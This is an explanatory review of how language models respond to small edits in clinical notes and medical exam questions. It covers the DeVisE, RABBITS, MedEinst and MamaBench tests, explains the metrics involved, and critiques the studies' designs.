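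The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With p for the probabilities before the edit and q for those after it:

KL = sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here the outcomes are death and survival, so KL = 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.15) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.85), or about 0.011. It would be zero if the edit had changed nothing. KL doesn't show whether the risk rose or fell. If the faster heart rate had lowered the risk to 0.05, the KL would have been 0.021, so a model that moved the wrong way would have looked more responsive. Swapping p and q gives a slightly different answer. The preprint used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that gives the same answer in either order because it compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two.

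The edit causes no flip, since the model gives survival the higher probability both before and after it. Correct direction depends only on whether the prediction moved in the same direction as the severity. The risk rose, so this edit counts as correct, and it would still count if the risk had risen only from 0.100 to 0.101.

Monotonicity looks at many edits together. The tester groups them by the change in severity, from −4 to +4, and averages the change in the prediction within each group. The averages should rise from one group to the next, and should be negative when severity falls and positive when it rises. Suppose that they come out as follows:

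| Change in severity | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in risk | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Six of the eight steps go up, so the monotonicity is 75%. With eight steps, the score can move only in jumps of 12.5 points. It can also be high when individual predictions are erratic, because averaging removes the noise. On raw notes in the preprint, zero-shot Phi 4, a general-purpose Microsoft model, scored 100% for monotonicity but 42% for correct direction.

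Perplexity change is different from the other measures because it doesn't involve a prediction about the patient. A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how unexpected the whole text is:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability) over all tokens)

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If an edit lowers the last probability to 1/64, the perplexity rises to 8. In a real note, the edited number is a tiny part of the text, so changing it has little effect on the average log-probability per token. In the preprint, this average fell by between 0.0008 and 0.0019, depending on the model. Even so, over a note of 1,000 tokens, a fall of 0.0019 per token makes the whole text almost seven times less likely.

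The notes became less likely whether an edit made the patient sicker or healthier. This is expected, because the real value usually fits the rest of the note best. Perplexity therefore measures how well a number fits its context, and an edit can raise perplexity without leading the model to predict a worse outcome.

For length of stay, the models predict one of four classes: up to 3 days, 3 to 7, 7 to 14, and more than 14. The researchers calculate an expected stay by multiplying each class's probability by a typical stay for that class and adding the results. With typical stays of 3, 7, 14 and 21 days, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 give an expected stay of 6.75 days. If the edit changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.07, the expected stay rises by about 17 hours to 7.44 days, but the predicted class stays the same.

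### The same edit in a raw note and in a template

The form of the note made a large difference to the mortality predictions. These are the averages over the eight models, from the results table of Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues (their discussion gives slightly different ones):

| Mortality prediction | Raw notes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Correct direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |

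The most likely reason is that a heart rate is one of only a few facts in a template, while a raw note also includes the patient's history, medicines and complaints. In the preprint, when an edit to a raw note lengthened the predicted stay, the average increase in the zero-shot models was 0.07 to 0.15 days, or roughly two to four hours. On templates, the same models' average increases were 1.0 to 3.7 days.

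With shifts that small, minor details such as how the model splits the new number into tokens could decide whether a prediction goes up or down. The models may link the vital sign to the right outcome but give it little weight, so the 67.1% doesn't necessarily mean that they misunderstand a third of the edits. The low weight is partly reasonable, since a fast heart rate matters less in a note that already describes terminal cancer. But the raw-note figure is still more relevant to a hospital, because its notes look very different from the templates.

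The averages also need a better baseline than chance. Most patients' vital signs start in or near the normal bin, so most edits make them worse. If the heart rate starts at 89, for example, 25 of the 30 new values fall outside the normal bin, and all 25 raise the severity. A model that raised the risk of death after every edit would get all 25 right. Some models come close to this. In the preprint, Meditron3-Phi4, a medical version of Phi 4, lengthened the predicted stay after 96% of the edits to templates. Correct direction would be more informative if it were reported separately for edits that make the patient worse and edits that make the patient better.

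### Accuracy when few patients die

About 70 of the 1,001 patients (7%) died, so predicting survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the same accuracy on the templates.

The model's other scores suggest that it was doing just that. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are right, and F1 combines precision with recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). One can calculate all three for each class in turn, and then average over the two classes. For the rule that everyone survives, this gives:

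| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Died | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

GPT-OSS-120B has a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.48. A model that always predicted survival would get the same three scores, so GPT-OSS-120B probably predicted survival for every patient, or nearly every one. If it did so for every patient, its F1 for deaths alone would be zero. The paper's table of simple baselines reports F1 for deaths alone, so those scores are not comparable with the 0.48 here.

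Yet the model's probabilities moved in the right direction after 82.4% of the edits. The model responds to vital signs, but its answer doesn't change if, for example, the risk of death rises from 0.02 to 0.20, because survival is still more likely. Such a model might be more useful to a hospital if it raised an alarm at a risk much lower than 0.5.

OpenBioLLM, a medical model built on Llama 3, has the opposite profile. Its accuracy on raw notes is 0.82, but its correct direction is the lowest of the eight models, at 54.8%. Its accuracy is also 11 points lower than predicting survival for every patient would achieve. An accuracy of 0.82 means about 180 errors, and only about 70 patients died, so the model must have predicted death for at least 110 patients who survived.

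The preprint's fine-tuned models had the same problem with length of stay. All four had an accuracy of 0.722 and an F1 of 0.210 on templates. A rule that predicts the shortest stay for every patient would get the same F1 if 72.2% of patients actually had the shortest stay (the average of 0.839 for that class and zero for the other three). Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues note that these models were heavily biased towards the shortest class. A reader could easily mistake their 0% flip rate for stability.

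A model can also change its estimate in the right direction almost every time and still be nearly useless at telling patients apart. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, asked a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate the chance that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The patient data came from MIMIC-IV and were mostly measurements rather than notes. They changed the breathing rate, oxygen level and oxygen supply together. The mildest edit that made a patient worse added 4 breaths per minute and 1 litre of oxygen per minute, and lowered the oxygen level by 2 points. The strongest added 14 breaths and 4 litres per minute, and lowered the oxygen level by 7 points.

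The predicted risk rose after 97% to 99.9% of the edits that made patients worse, and fell after 87% to 92% of those that made them better. The strongest worsening edits raised the risk by 45 points on average, while the strongest improving edits lowered it by 26. Part of this gap could arise because a low risk has more room to rise than to fall, but for moderate and strong edits a gap remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for that. To control for the effect of adding text, they also repeated the old measurements, which left the prediction unchanged 97% of the time.

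The model's AUROC, however, was about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The study made ranking unusually hard by matching each patient who later needed a ventilator with one who did not, of the same sex, a similar age and in the same type of unit. Even so, a model that raises its estimate whenever breathing gets worse has learned something true but basic, and it may not be able to tell which of two patients with bad breathing is in more danger. The model's estimates also depended heavily on the previous risk estimate in the prompt, which was presented as its own. When the researchers changed that figure from 10% to 90% and left the patient's measurements alone, the new estimate rose by 26 points.

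### Age, gender and ethnicity again

DeVisE also edits demographics. In the published version, these edits changed up to 23% of a model's answers, and the models predicted longer stays for patients described as Black.

The preprint gives more detail. This table shows the average change in expected stay, in days, when the five zero-shot models read edited templates:

| Model | Aged 18–35 | Aged 76–100 | Woman | Man | Black | White |
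|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | −1.03 | +0.52 | −0.13 | +0.14 | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3 | −2.22 | +1.60 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 | −2.63 | +0.93 | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.03 |
| OpenBioLLM | −1.39 | +1.56 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.53 | −0.11 |
| Phi 4 | −4.28 | +3.36 | −0.12 | +0.15 | +0.39 | −0.02 |

Age has by far the largest effect. All five models predict a longer stay after an edit to "Black". The preprint's text states that every model predicted a shorter stay, but this is true only of the fine-tuned models, where the difference was at most 0.05 days. About 69% of the patients were White, so the "Black" column mostly shows the effect of changing a patient's description from White to Black.

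OpenBioLLM's increase of 0.53 days is large for a single word. Edits to vital signs that lengthened this model's predicted stay on a template did so by an average of 1.03 days, only about twice as much. The 0.53-day increase was also fairly consistent across patients, with a standard deviation of 0.25 days, so very few can have had a shorter predicted stay. The group averages that van Aken and colleagues published could not have shown this consistency.

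Whether a longer predicted stay would harm Black patients depends on how a hospital used the prediction. The hospital might reserve a bed for longer, or it might delay admitting someone who seemed likely to occupy one for weeks. These figures come from templates, where ethnicity is one of only a few facts, so the effect in a full note is probably much smaller.

### When the expected direction is wrong

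The severity scale determines which responses count as correct, so any mistake in it affects the results. The preprint's table seems to contain a serious mistake, because it gives values below normal negative scores, such as −3 for an oxygen level of 91% or less. If the researchers subtracted these scores with their minus signs, a drop in oxygen from 98% to 80% would count as a fall in severity, and a model would have to predict a shorter stay to be marked correct.

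The preprint is inconsistent on this point, and one of its worked examples ignores the minus sign. But the results are hard to explain any other way. Meditron3-Phi4 predicted a longer stay after 96% of the template edits, most of which should have made the patient worse, but it scored only 35% for correct direction. No model in the preprint reached 50%. The published version avoids the problem by treating very low and very high values as equally severe, so its much higher scores are not evidence that the models improved.

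Equal severity is still a crude assumption. A change in heart rate from 35 to 150 counts as no change, though patients with those two rates would need very different treatment. The blood pressure bins also look doubtful. They follow advice from the American Heart Association, under which a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of 135 is worse than one of 95. That is sensible for the long-term danger of high blood pressure, but in intensive care a pressure of 95 is often more worrying, so a model might be marked wrong for reasonably predicting a higher risk at 95.

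Length-of-stay results are harder to interpret than mortality results, because patients who die quickly have short stays. A heart rate of 10, for example, is extremely dangerous but is unlikely to lead to two weeks in hospital.

### Patients who could not exist

Drawing values evenly from each bin produces many numbers that doctors almost never see. The lowest bin for oxygen saturation runs from 1% to 91%. Levels of 88% to 91% are common in sick patients, but they make up only 4 of the 91 possible values, and about half the draws will be 46% or lower. In the lowest heart rate bin, a rate of 7 is as likely to be drawn as a rate of 38.

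DeVisE edits systolic and diastolic blood pressure separately, which can produce physically impossible combinations. Systolic pressure is the peak with each heartbeat and diastolic pressure is the low point between beats, so systolic must be higher. The preprint's lowest systolic range is 1 to 70, but the patients' average diastolic pressure was 71. For a typical patient, any systolic value in that range would be lower than the diastolic pressure.

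An edit that creates an impossible patient can still expose a fault in the model. If the predicted risk of death falls when the systolic pressure is changed to 45, the model is responding to that number in the wrong direction, and a typing error in a real note could trigger the same response. The edit cannot show what the model would predict for a real patient with a pressure of 45. That patient's note would probably also mention shock, cold skin and drugs to raise the blood pressure, and the model might rely on those words far more than on the number.

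A lack of response is even harder to interpret. A doctor who read "systolic 45" in a note about a patient chatting comfortably would suspect a mistake and measure it again. A model that ignored the number for the same reason would fail the test. Some evidence suggests that models seldom detect such errors reliably. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the treatment in a medical question with something implausible, in one case a toaster. The models' written reasoning often showed some awareness that a non-medical word was out of place when the prompt contained no supporting evidence. That awareness dropped sharply when the prompt included evidence edited to match the replacement. The task was different, but the result suggests that a model that doesn't respond to an impossible blood pressure is more likely to have overlooked the problem than to have suspected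 a mistake.

Testers can avoid much of this by choosing more realistic edits. *Vital Trace* (2026) works in the opposite direction, moving abnormal values back to normal and checking that the predicted risk falls. For instance, it changes an oxygen level below 92% to 95% and a breathing rate above 24 to 20. Each new value is plausible on its own, but the rest of the record may still describe someone who is struggling to breathe. Zeng and Zhang reduced that conflict by changing three related measurements together and keeping them within physiological limits, but they too warn against treating the results as courses a real illness might take.

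*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method but does not test it on clinical notes. The tester first writes down which changes are possible, including rules that link several values and the knock-on effects of each change. For example, systolic blood pressure must exceed diastolic, and a fall in blood pressure might raise the heart rate. A program then samples only from the patients that these rules allow. A tester needs at least 299 samples to conclude, with a 5% chance of being wrong, that fewer than 1% of the possible edits to one patient would produce a particular answer, even if none of the samples produces it. DeVisE has about 167 edits per patient, spread over all the vital signs and demographics, so it is much better suited to measuring average responses than to showing how a model behaves with any one patient.

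## Test sentences and rewritten exam questions with a known right answer

DeVisE could mark a model's response to a new heart rate only against a severity scale, and parts of that scale were doubtful. Other tests avoid this problem by using edits for which the correct answer is known. For example, a sentence that denies a side effect does not report one, and Advil is ibuprofen, so swapping the names in an exam question does not change the correct answer. The tester can mark every answer right or wrong, though it may still be unclear why a model makes more mistakes after the edit.

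### Template sentences about side effects

An adverse drug effect is harm caused by taking a medicine. Patients often mention these effects on social media without reporting them officially, so researchers train models to find the posts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024) trained two small BERT-era models on 28,468 posts, of which 8.75% described an adverse effect. BioRedditBERT had already been trained on medical papers and Reddit health discussions, while XLM-RoBERTa is a general multilingual model. Their F1 scores for adverse effects on held-out posts were almost identical, at 0.698 and 0.700.

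The researchers then wrote 99 sentences with gaps for a drug and an effect, and filled the gaps to make 11,265 test cases. In CheckList's terms, these are minimum functionality tests. For each ability, the table gives an example and the share of cases that each model labelled correctly. The drugs are antidepressants.

| Ability | Example | Adverse effect? | BioRedditBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
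| Order of events | "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft." | yes | 48% | 25% |
| Positive tone | "I'm taking cymbalta and experiencing cravings for sweets. Still, I am happy …" | yes | 72% | 68% |
| Welcome side effect | "… experiencing weight loss. I'm happy because I was trying to lose weight anyway." | no | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Negation of the effect | "I am taking zoloft without suffering from acid reflux." | no | 92% | 94% |
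| Negation of something else | "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered Insomnia." | yes | 60% | 41% |

The F1 scores could hardly have revealed these differences, because such sentences are rare. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, annotators found eight that expressed the order of events and one for each of the other abilities. At that rate, the test set of about 5,700 posts would contain roughly 46 that express the order of events and six for each of the other abilities.

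The negation results may come from the training data. To help the models learn negation, MacPhail and colleagues had included 246 posts that other researchers had rewritten to deny an adverse effect. All 246 had the label "no adverse effect", so a model could have learned that any "not" in a post means no adverse effect. That shortcut fails when the "not" applies to something other than the effect.

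The number of test cases makes the results look more precise than they are. The 300 cases in the table's last row come from four base sentences, each filled with 75 combinations of drug and effect. A model that always failed on one of the four sentences would lose 25 points, more than the 19-point gap between the two models.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Someone who reads "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft" might not conclude that Zoloft caused the reflux. In the training posts, annotators counted an effect as adverse only if the patient connected it with the drug, but in the template sentences, any effect that came after the drug is labelled adverse. Some of the answers counted as failures in the tests of word order may therefore be reasonable.

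### Statements about clinical trials

SemEval is a yearly set of language-processing competitions. In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave teams breast cancer trial reports and short statements about them. A system had to decide whether the report supported each statement (entailment) or contradicted it. The test set had 500 original statements and 5,000 edited ones, and the organisers kept the types of edit secret until testing ended.

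They scored the edits with two measures. Let f be the system's answer, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction, y an original statement and x its edited version:

consistency = (1/N) × sum of (1 − |f(y) − f(x)|), over edits that keep the correct label

faithfulness = (1/N) × sum of |f(y) − f(x)|, over edits that change the correct label, if the system got the original right

N is the number of edits in each sum. Consistency is the share of answers that stay the same when they should, and faithfulness is the share of correct answers that change when they should.

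One original statement is "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days". The report supports it, so the correct answer is 1. If a system gives that answer, its score then depends on how it responds to edited versions of the statement. The organisers' meaning-preserving edit changes the ending to "lasts 2 weeks". If the system still answers 1, the edit adds 1 − |1 − 1| = 1 to the consistency sum, and if it switches to 0, the edit adds nothing. Their meaning-changing edit changes the duration to "3 hours". In this case, a switch to 0 adds |1 − 0| = 1 to the faithfulness sum, and an unchanged answer adds nothing.

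If the system had wrongly answered 0 to the original, the "3 hours" edit would not count. But answering 0 again for "2 weeks" would get full marks for consistency, because consistency does not depend on whether the answers are right. A system that always answered "entailment" would have a consistency of 1 but a faithfulness of 0.

The organisers analysed 25 systems, built on models from 2024 or earlier. F1 here is the score on the original statements.

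| Team and model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Edinburgh Clinical NLP, GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| YNU-HPCC, DeBERTa | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Saama Technologies, Gemini Pro and Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Concordia University, BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The Edinburgh and YNU-HPCC systems differ by one point on F1 but by 28 points on faithfulness. Concordia's system almost never changed a correct answer when the meaning changed, but changed most of its answers when the meaning stayed the same. Answering "entailment" to nearly every edited statement would produce both results.

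Most teams found consistency harder than faithfulness, with average scores of 0.67 and 0.72 respectively. Only one system reached 0.8 for consistency. Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, had their model reason through each statement several times and took the majority answer, which raised consistency by only 0.75 percentage points over reasoning once. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2026), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, found in an error analysis that their system relied on simple shortcuts, especially when an edit preserved the meaning.

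Faithfulness may have been easier partly because of how the organisers built the test. Every statement they rewrote as a contradiction has the label "contradiction", so most of the edits that count towards faithfulness change the correct answer from entailment to contradiction. A system inclined to answer "contradiction" when in doubt would do well on them.

### Swapping generic and brand names for drugs

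Patients often call a drug by its brand name, but exam questions nearly always use the generic name. For *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the RABBITS dataset by replacing generic names with brand names in existing questions. They used 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those where the brand-name product was a skin cream but the patient was receiving the drug into a vein.

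The researchers tested 23 models in June 2024. Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average. Llama 3 70B dropped from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%. Phi-3-medium fell the most, from 65.4% to 56.9%. Two models improved, including Gemini 1 Pro, which gained 4 points. The commercial models' results call for some caution because GPT-3.5 Turbo supposedly scored 97.3% on the original questions, 7 points more than the newer and stronger GPT-4o.

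The larger models did know the brand names, getting over 97% right when Gallifant and colleagues asked them to match brand and generic names in a multiple-choice quiz. But a generic name also contains a clue that a brand name lacks. Names ending in -olol, for example, usually belong to beta blockers, which slow the heart. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (Ai2, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 seemed to rely on such word parts for 12% to 18% of the drugs tested, and showed little drug-specific knowledge for another 51% to 59%. Medical students use the same endings, so the swap might well lower their scores too.

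### Replacing the correct option

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option (in one question, "Reassurance") with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked that the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. In March and April 2025, the researchers ran six models on both versions, asking them to reason step by step.

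All six models did worse on the rewritten questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% (6 fewer correct answers), o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, but the article's text and table don't match on how much each of them lost. With only 68 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

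DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained specifically to reason, lost the least. Newer reasoning models may lose even less, but we can't tell from their ordinary exam scores. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. The older o3-mini also scored 95.6% on Bedi and colleagues' original questions, yet it lost 16 points on the rewritten ones.

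### Adding irrelevant sentences

Exam vignettes contain little irrelevant detail, unlike real conversations with patients. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added ten irrelevant sentences to each of 512 MedQA cases, such as one about a patient's new fishing boat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the sentences, and software inserted them at random between the original ones. A clinician reviewed 51 of the cases and judged every added sentence in them medically insignificant. The models had to name the diagnosis without answer choices, and the researchers averaged the results of three runs.

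All nine models lost accuracy, by 1.5 to 9.4 points. The strongest, gpt-oss-120b, fell from 80.9% to 79.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72.6% to 70.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest fall, from 38.9% to 29.5%. Cai and colleagues then varied the inserted text for two of the weaker models:

| Inserted text | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 40.5% |
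| One sentence | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| Five sentences | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| Ten sentences, scattered | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Ten sentences, in one block | 32.9% | 36.9% |
| Blank spaces in place of the ten sentences | 39.0% | 39.9% |

Blank spaces did almost no harm, so Cai and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the sentences distracts the models, not the extra length. This is probably right, although a model's tokenizer can compress a long run of spaces into a few tokens, which would make the blank version much shorter than the sentences it replaces.

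In one case, a man has kidney failure after a heart procedure, and the correct cause is cholesterol that broke loose and blocked small blood vessels. An added sentence mentions that he recently chose granite countertops for his kitchen. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma, explaining that granite contains silica and that silica is a risk factor for scleroderma. Silica dust is indeed a risk factor, but choosing a countertop hardly exposes anyone to the dust, so the detail should have had little bearing on the diagnosis.

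### Memorised patterns or harder questions

Bedi and colleagues argue that replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" leaves the clinical reasoning unchanged, so a model that reasoned would keep its score. They think a drop suggests that the model was matching patterns from its training data. Another possible explanation is that the rewritten question is harder for anyone. A student who half remembers a treatment may recognise it in a list, but will struggle to reject four plausible treatments with confidence.

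Human scores partly support the second explanation. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the correct answer. That drop of about 20 points is larger than those of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and about half that of Llama 3.3. The comparison is rough because the students took a different exam and started from a much lower score. But people do not always struggle when the correct answer is missing. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) reports a non-medical test on which people scored 97.7% when some questions had no correct option, while the models scored around 80%. The questions were easy enough that people got them all right when the answer was present, so they could presumably tell when it was missing.

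Doctors' scores on the same 68 questions would be the most useful evidence. Each doctor could answer half of them in the original form and half in the rewritten form, so nobody saw the same case twice. If doctors' scores fell from, say, 85% to 65%, Llama 3.3's loss of 38 points would be 18 points more than the added difficulty could easily explain, while o3-mini's loss of 16 would need no special explanation. Bedi and colleagues did not test any people, and neither did Gallifant or Cai and their colleagues.

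Even a drop in accuracy much larger than the doctors' would not prove memorisation, because a model may be avoiding the new option. *None of the Others* (2025), which introduced the test that Bedi and colleagues used, found accuracy losses of 10% to 92.5% and attributed them largely to memorisation. But some models did worse than random guessing, and the paper suggests they had learned that "None of the others" is rarely the right choice. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes a related explanation, that models pick the best available choice even if none is correct.

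Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on general exam questions, and their results also suggest that the option "None of the above" is itself difficult for models. Scores fell by 30% to 50% when it was the correct answer, but hardly changed when it replaced a wrong option. Scores also depended on the option's exact wording. GPT-4o mini scored 38% when it read "Answer not found" and 49% with another phrase that meant the same thing. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on examples with this option, which raised its score from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where the option was correct and left its score on ordinary questions almost unchanged. A model that had only memorised answers should not have improved that much. However, its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "None of the above" was a wrong option, so part of the gain came from choosing it more often.

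Another way to look for memorisation is to compare questions that a model has probably seen with ones it has not. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) does this with reworded questions, comparing subjects whose questions are common online with subjects whose questions are rarer. Gallifant and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from each exam question, and found matches for 99% of the MedQA test questions but only 34% of the MedMCQA ones. Across the 23 models, brand names lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA, the opposite of what one would expect if memorisation caused the drop.

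Gallifant and colleagues think that contamination explains this as well, presumably because a model that has memorised a question can still recognise it with one name changed. But if large and small drops can both be signs of memorisation, the size of the drop is not evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that MedMCQA questions typically ask for a single fact, so the drug's name is a larger part of the question than it is in a long MedQA vignette.

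The comparison of ordinary and fine-tuned models is more convincing. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra medical training scored 85% on the original questions, against 60% for the ordinary model. With brand names, the scores were 70% and 53%. The extra training therefore raised the score by 25 points on the original wording and 17 on the new wording, which suggests that about a third of the gain depended on the familiar names.

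Cai and colleagues' results only weakly support their suggestion that models with large drops may have seen the test questions in training. Distraction seems to be the better explanation. The researchers also had Claude rewrite each case in an informal style, which should disrupt a memorised text far more than inserting sentences between the original ones. Yet rewriting lowered scores by at most 3.6 points, and seven of the nine models lost more from the irrelevant sentences.

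If a model's accuracy falls after an edit that should make a question easier, added difficulty cannot explain the fall. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), researchers gave models questions about medical images without the images, then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. A person could often have spotted the only option that fitted, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that it had been using familiar combinations of question and options. However, because the images were missing, the test measures how GPT-5 guesses, and the model may behave differently when it can see the images.

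Wrong answers can also help show whether a model recalls answers or works them out. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, describes how the two kinds of model should differ. A model that recalls answers may fail when a paraphrase disguises a familiar question, and will tend to repeat the old answer when a small edit has made it wrong. A model that works out the answer should still solve the paraphrased question, and should change its answer after the edit. Bedi and colleagues' test cannot detect a repeated answer, because it removes the old answer from the list. To detect one, a tester has to change the case so that a different answer becomes correct, and keep the old answer in the list.

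## Small edits that change the correct diagnosis

Most of the edits to exam questions should not have changed the answer, so a model that changed its answer was too sensitive. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same diagnosis after a decisive finding has changed. Two 2026 benchmarks, MedEinst and MamaBench, test for this failure with pairs of cases in which a small edit makes a different diagnosis correct, as in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues.

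### One changed sentence in MedEinst

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs from DDXPlus, a large collection of computer-generated patients with 49 possible diseases. *MedEinst* is named after the Einstellung effect. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that people who had learned a long method for solving a puzzle often kept using it when a much shorter one would have worked.

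The researchers made the pairs in four steps:

1. Select patients for whom DDXPlus gives the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor almost the same probability, less than half a percentage point apart.
2. Have a language model turn the patient's data into a first-person description.
3. Have a model find the phrase that best separates the correct diagnosis from the competitor, and rewrite that one sentence so that it points to the competitor.
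4. Ask three language models whether the edited case supports the new diagnosis, and keep the pair if at least two agree.

In one pair of descriptions, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heart rate and low oxygen. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the edited version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. Both versions mention that a relative has had a collapsed lung. The baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

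Chen and colleagues report two measures of performance on the pairs:

robust accuracy = pairs with both diagnoses right ÷ all pairs

Bias Trap Rate = pairs in which the model repeats the original diagnosis ÷ pairs in which it got the original case right

They tested 15 language models and two systems that combine several model calls. The table shows five of the models, and its last three columns cover only the pairs in which the model got the original right. The share of repeats is the published Bias Trap Rate, and the other two shares are calculated from the published accuracies.

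| Model | Original right | Both right | New diagnosis right | Old diagnosis repeated | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

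With 49 diseases to choose from, random errors would seldom match the old diagnosis, so the repeats clearly come from the details that the two versions share. The table gives little support for Chen and colleagues' further claim that stronger models are more prone to the effect. GPT-5 has a higher Bias Trap Rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both get the edited case right 29% of the time, so they differ only in which wrong answers they give. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate of the 15 models because so many of its errors are diagnoses other than the old one.

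Choosing near-tied cases also makes a model more likely to repeat its original diagnosis after the edit. If two diseases fit a description about equally well, a model that gets the original right may simply be biased towards that disease, and one new sentence then has to overcome the bias. Unlike Luchins's volunteers, a model that reads each version separately has no earlier solution to reuse.

GPT-5's written reasoning left out the changed finding in a little over 35% of its errors. In the rest, the reasoning mentioned the finding, but GPT-5 still chose the wrong diagnosis. The researchers used GPT-5 itself to sort the errors, and human experts who checked a subset mostly agreed with the results.

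Chen and colleagues also built a system around a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. The system looks up medical evidence and checks each candidate diagnosis against it. Robust accuracy doubled, from 11.9% to 24.2%, mostly because the system got more of the original cases right (69.5%, up from 40.3%). Among the original cases it got right, accuracy on the edited versions rose only from 29% to 35%.

### Expert-written pairs in MamaBench

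For *MamaBench* (2026), Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues had three clinicians write every case by hand. The team works mainly at HelpMum, a Nigerian maternal health organisation, and the 217 pairs cover pregnancy, gynaecology and childhood illness. Patients or parents describe the problem in their own words, as in "He is 10 days old and refusing to eat". For each base case, the clinicians changed as few details as they could to make another diagnosis correct. They used five kinds of edit, shown here with invented examples:

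| Kind of edit | Base case | Edited case |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom substitution | Painless bleeding in late pregnancy (low-lying placenta) | Bleeding with constant pain and a hard womb (placenta separating early) |
| Severity escalation | High blood pressure and protein in the urine (pre-eclampsia) | The same, followed by a seizure (eclampsia) |
| Risk factor modification | Newborn breathing fast after a planned caesarean (fluid left in the lungs) | Newborn breathing fast after passing stool into the waters (inhaled stool) |
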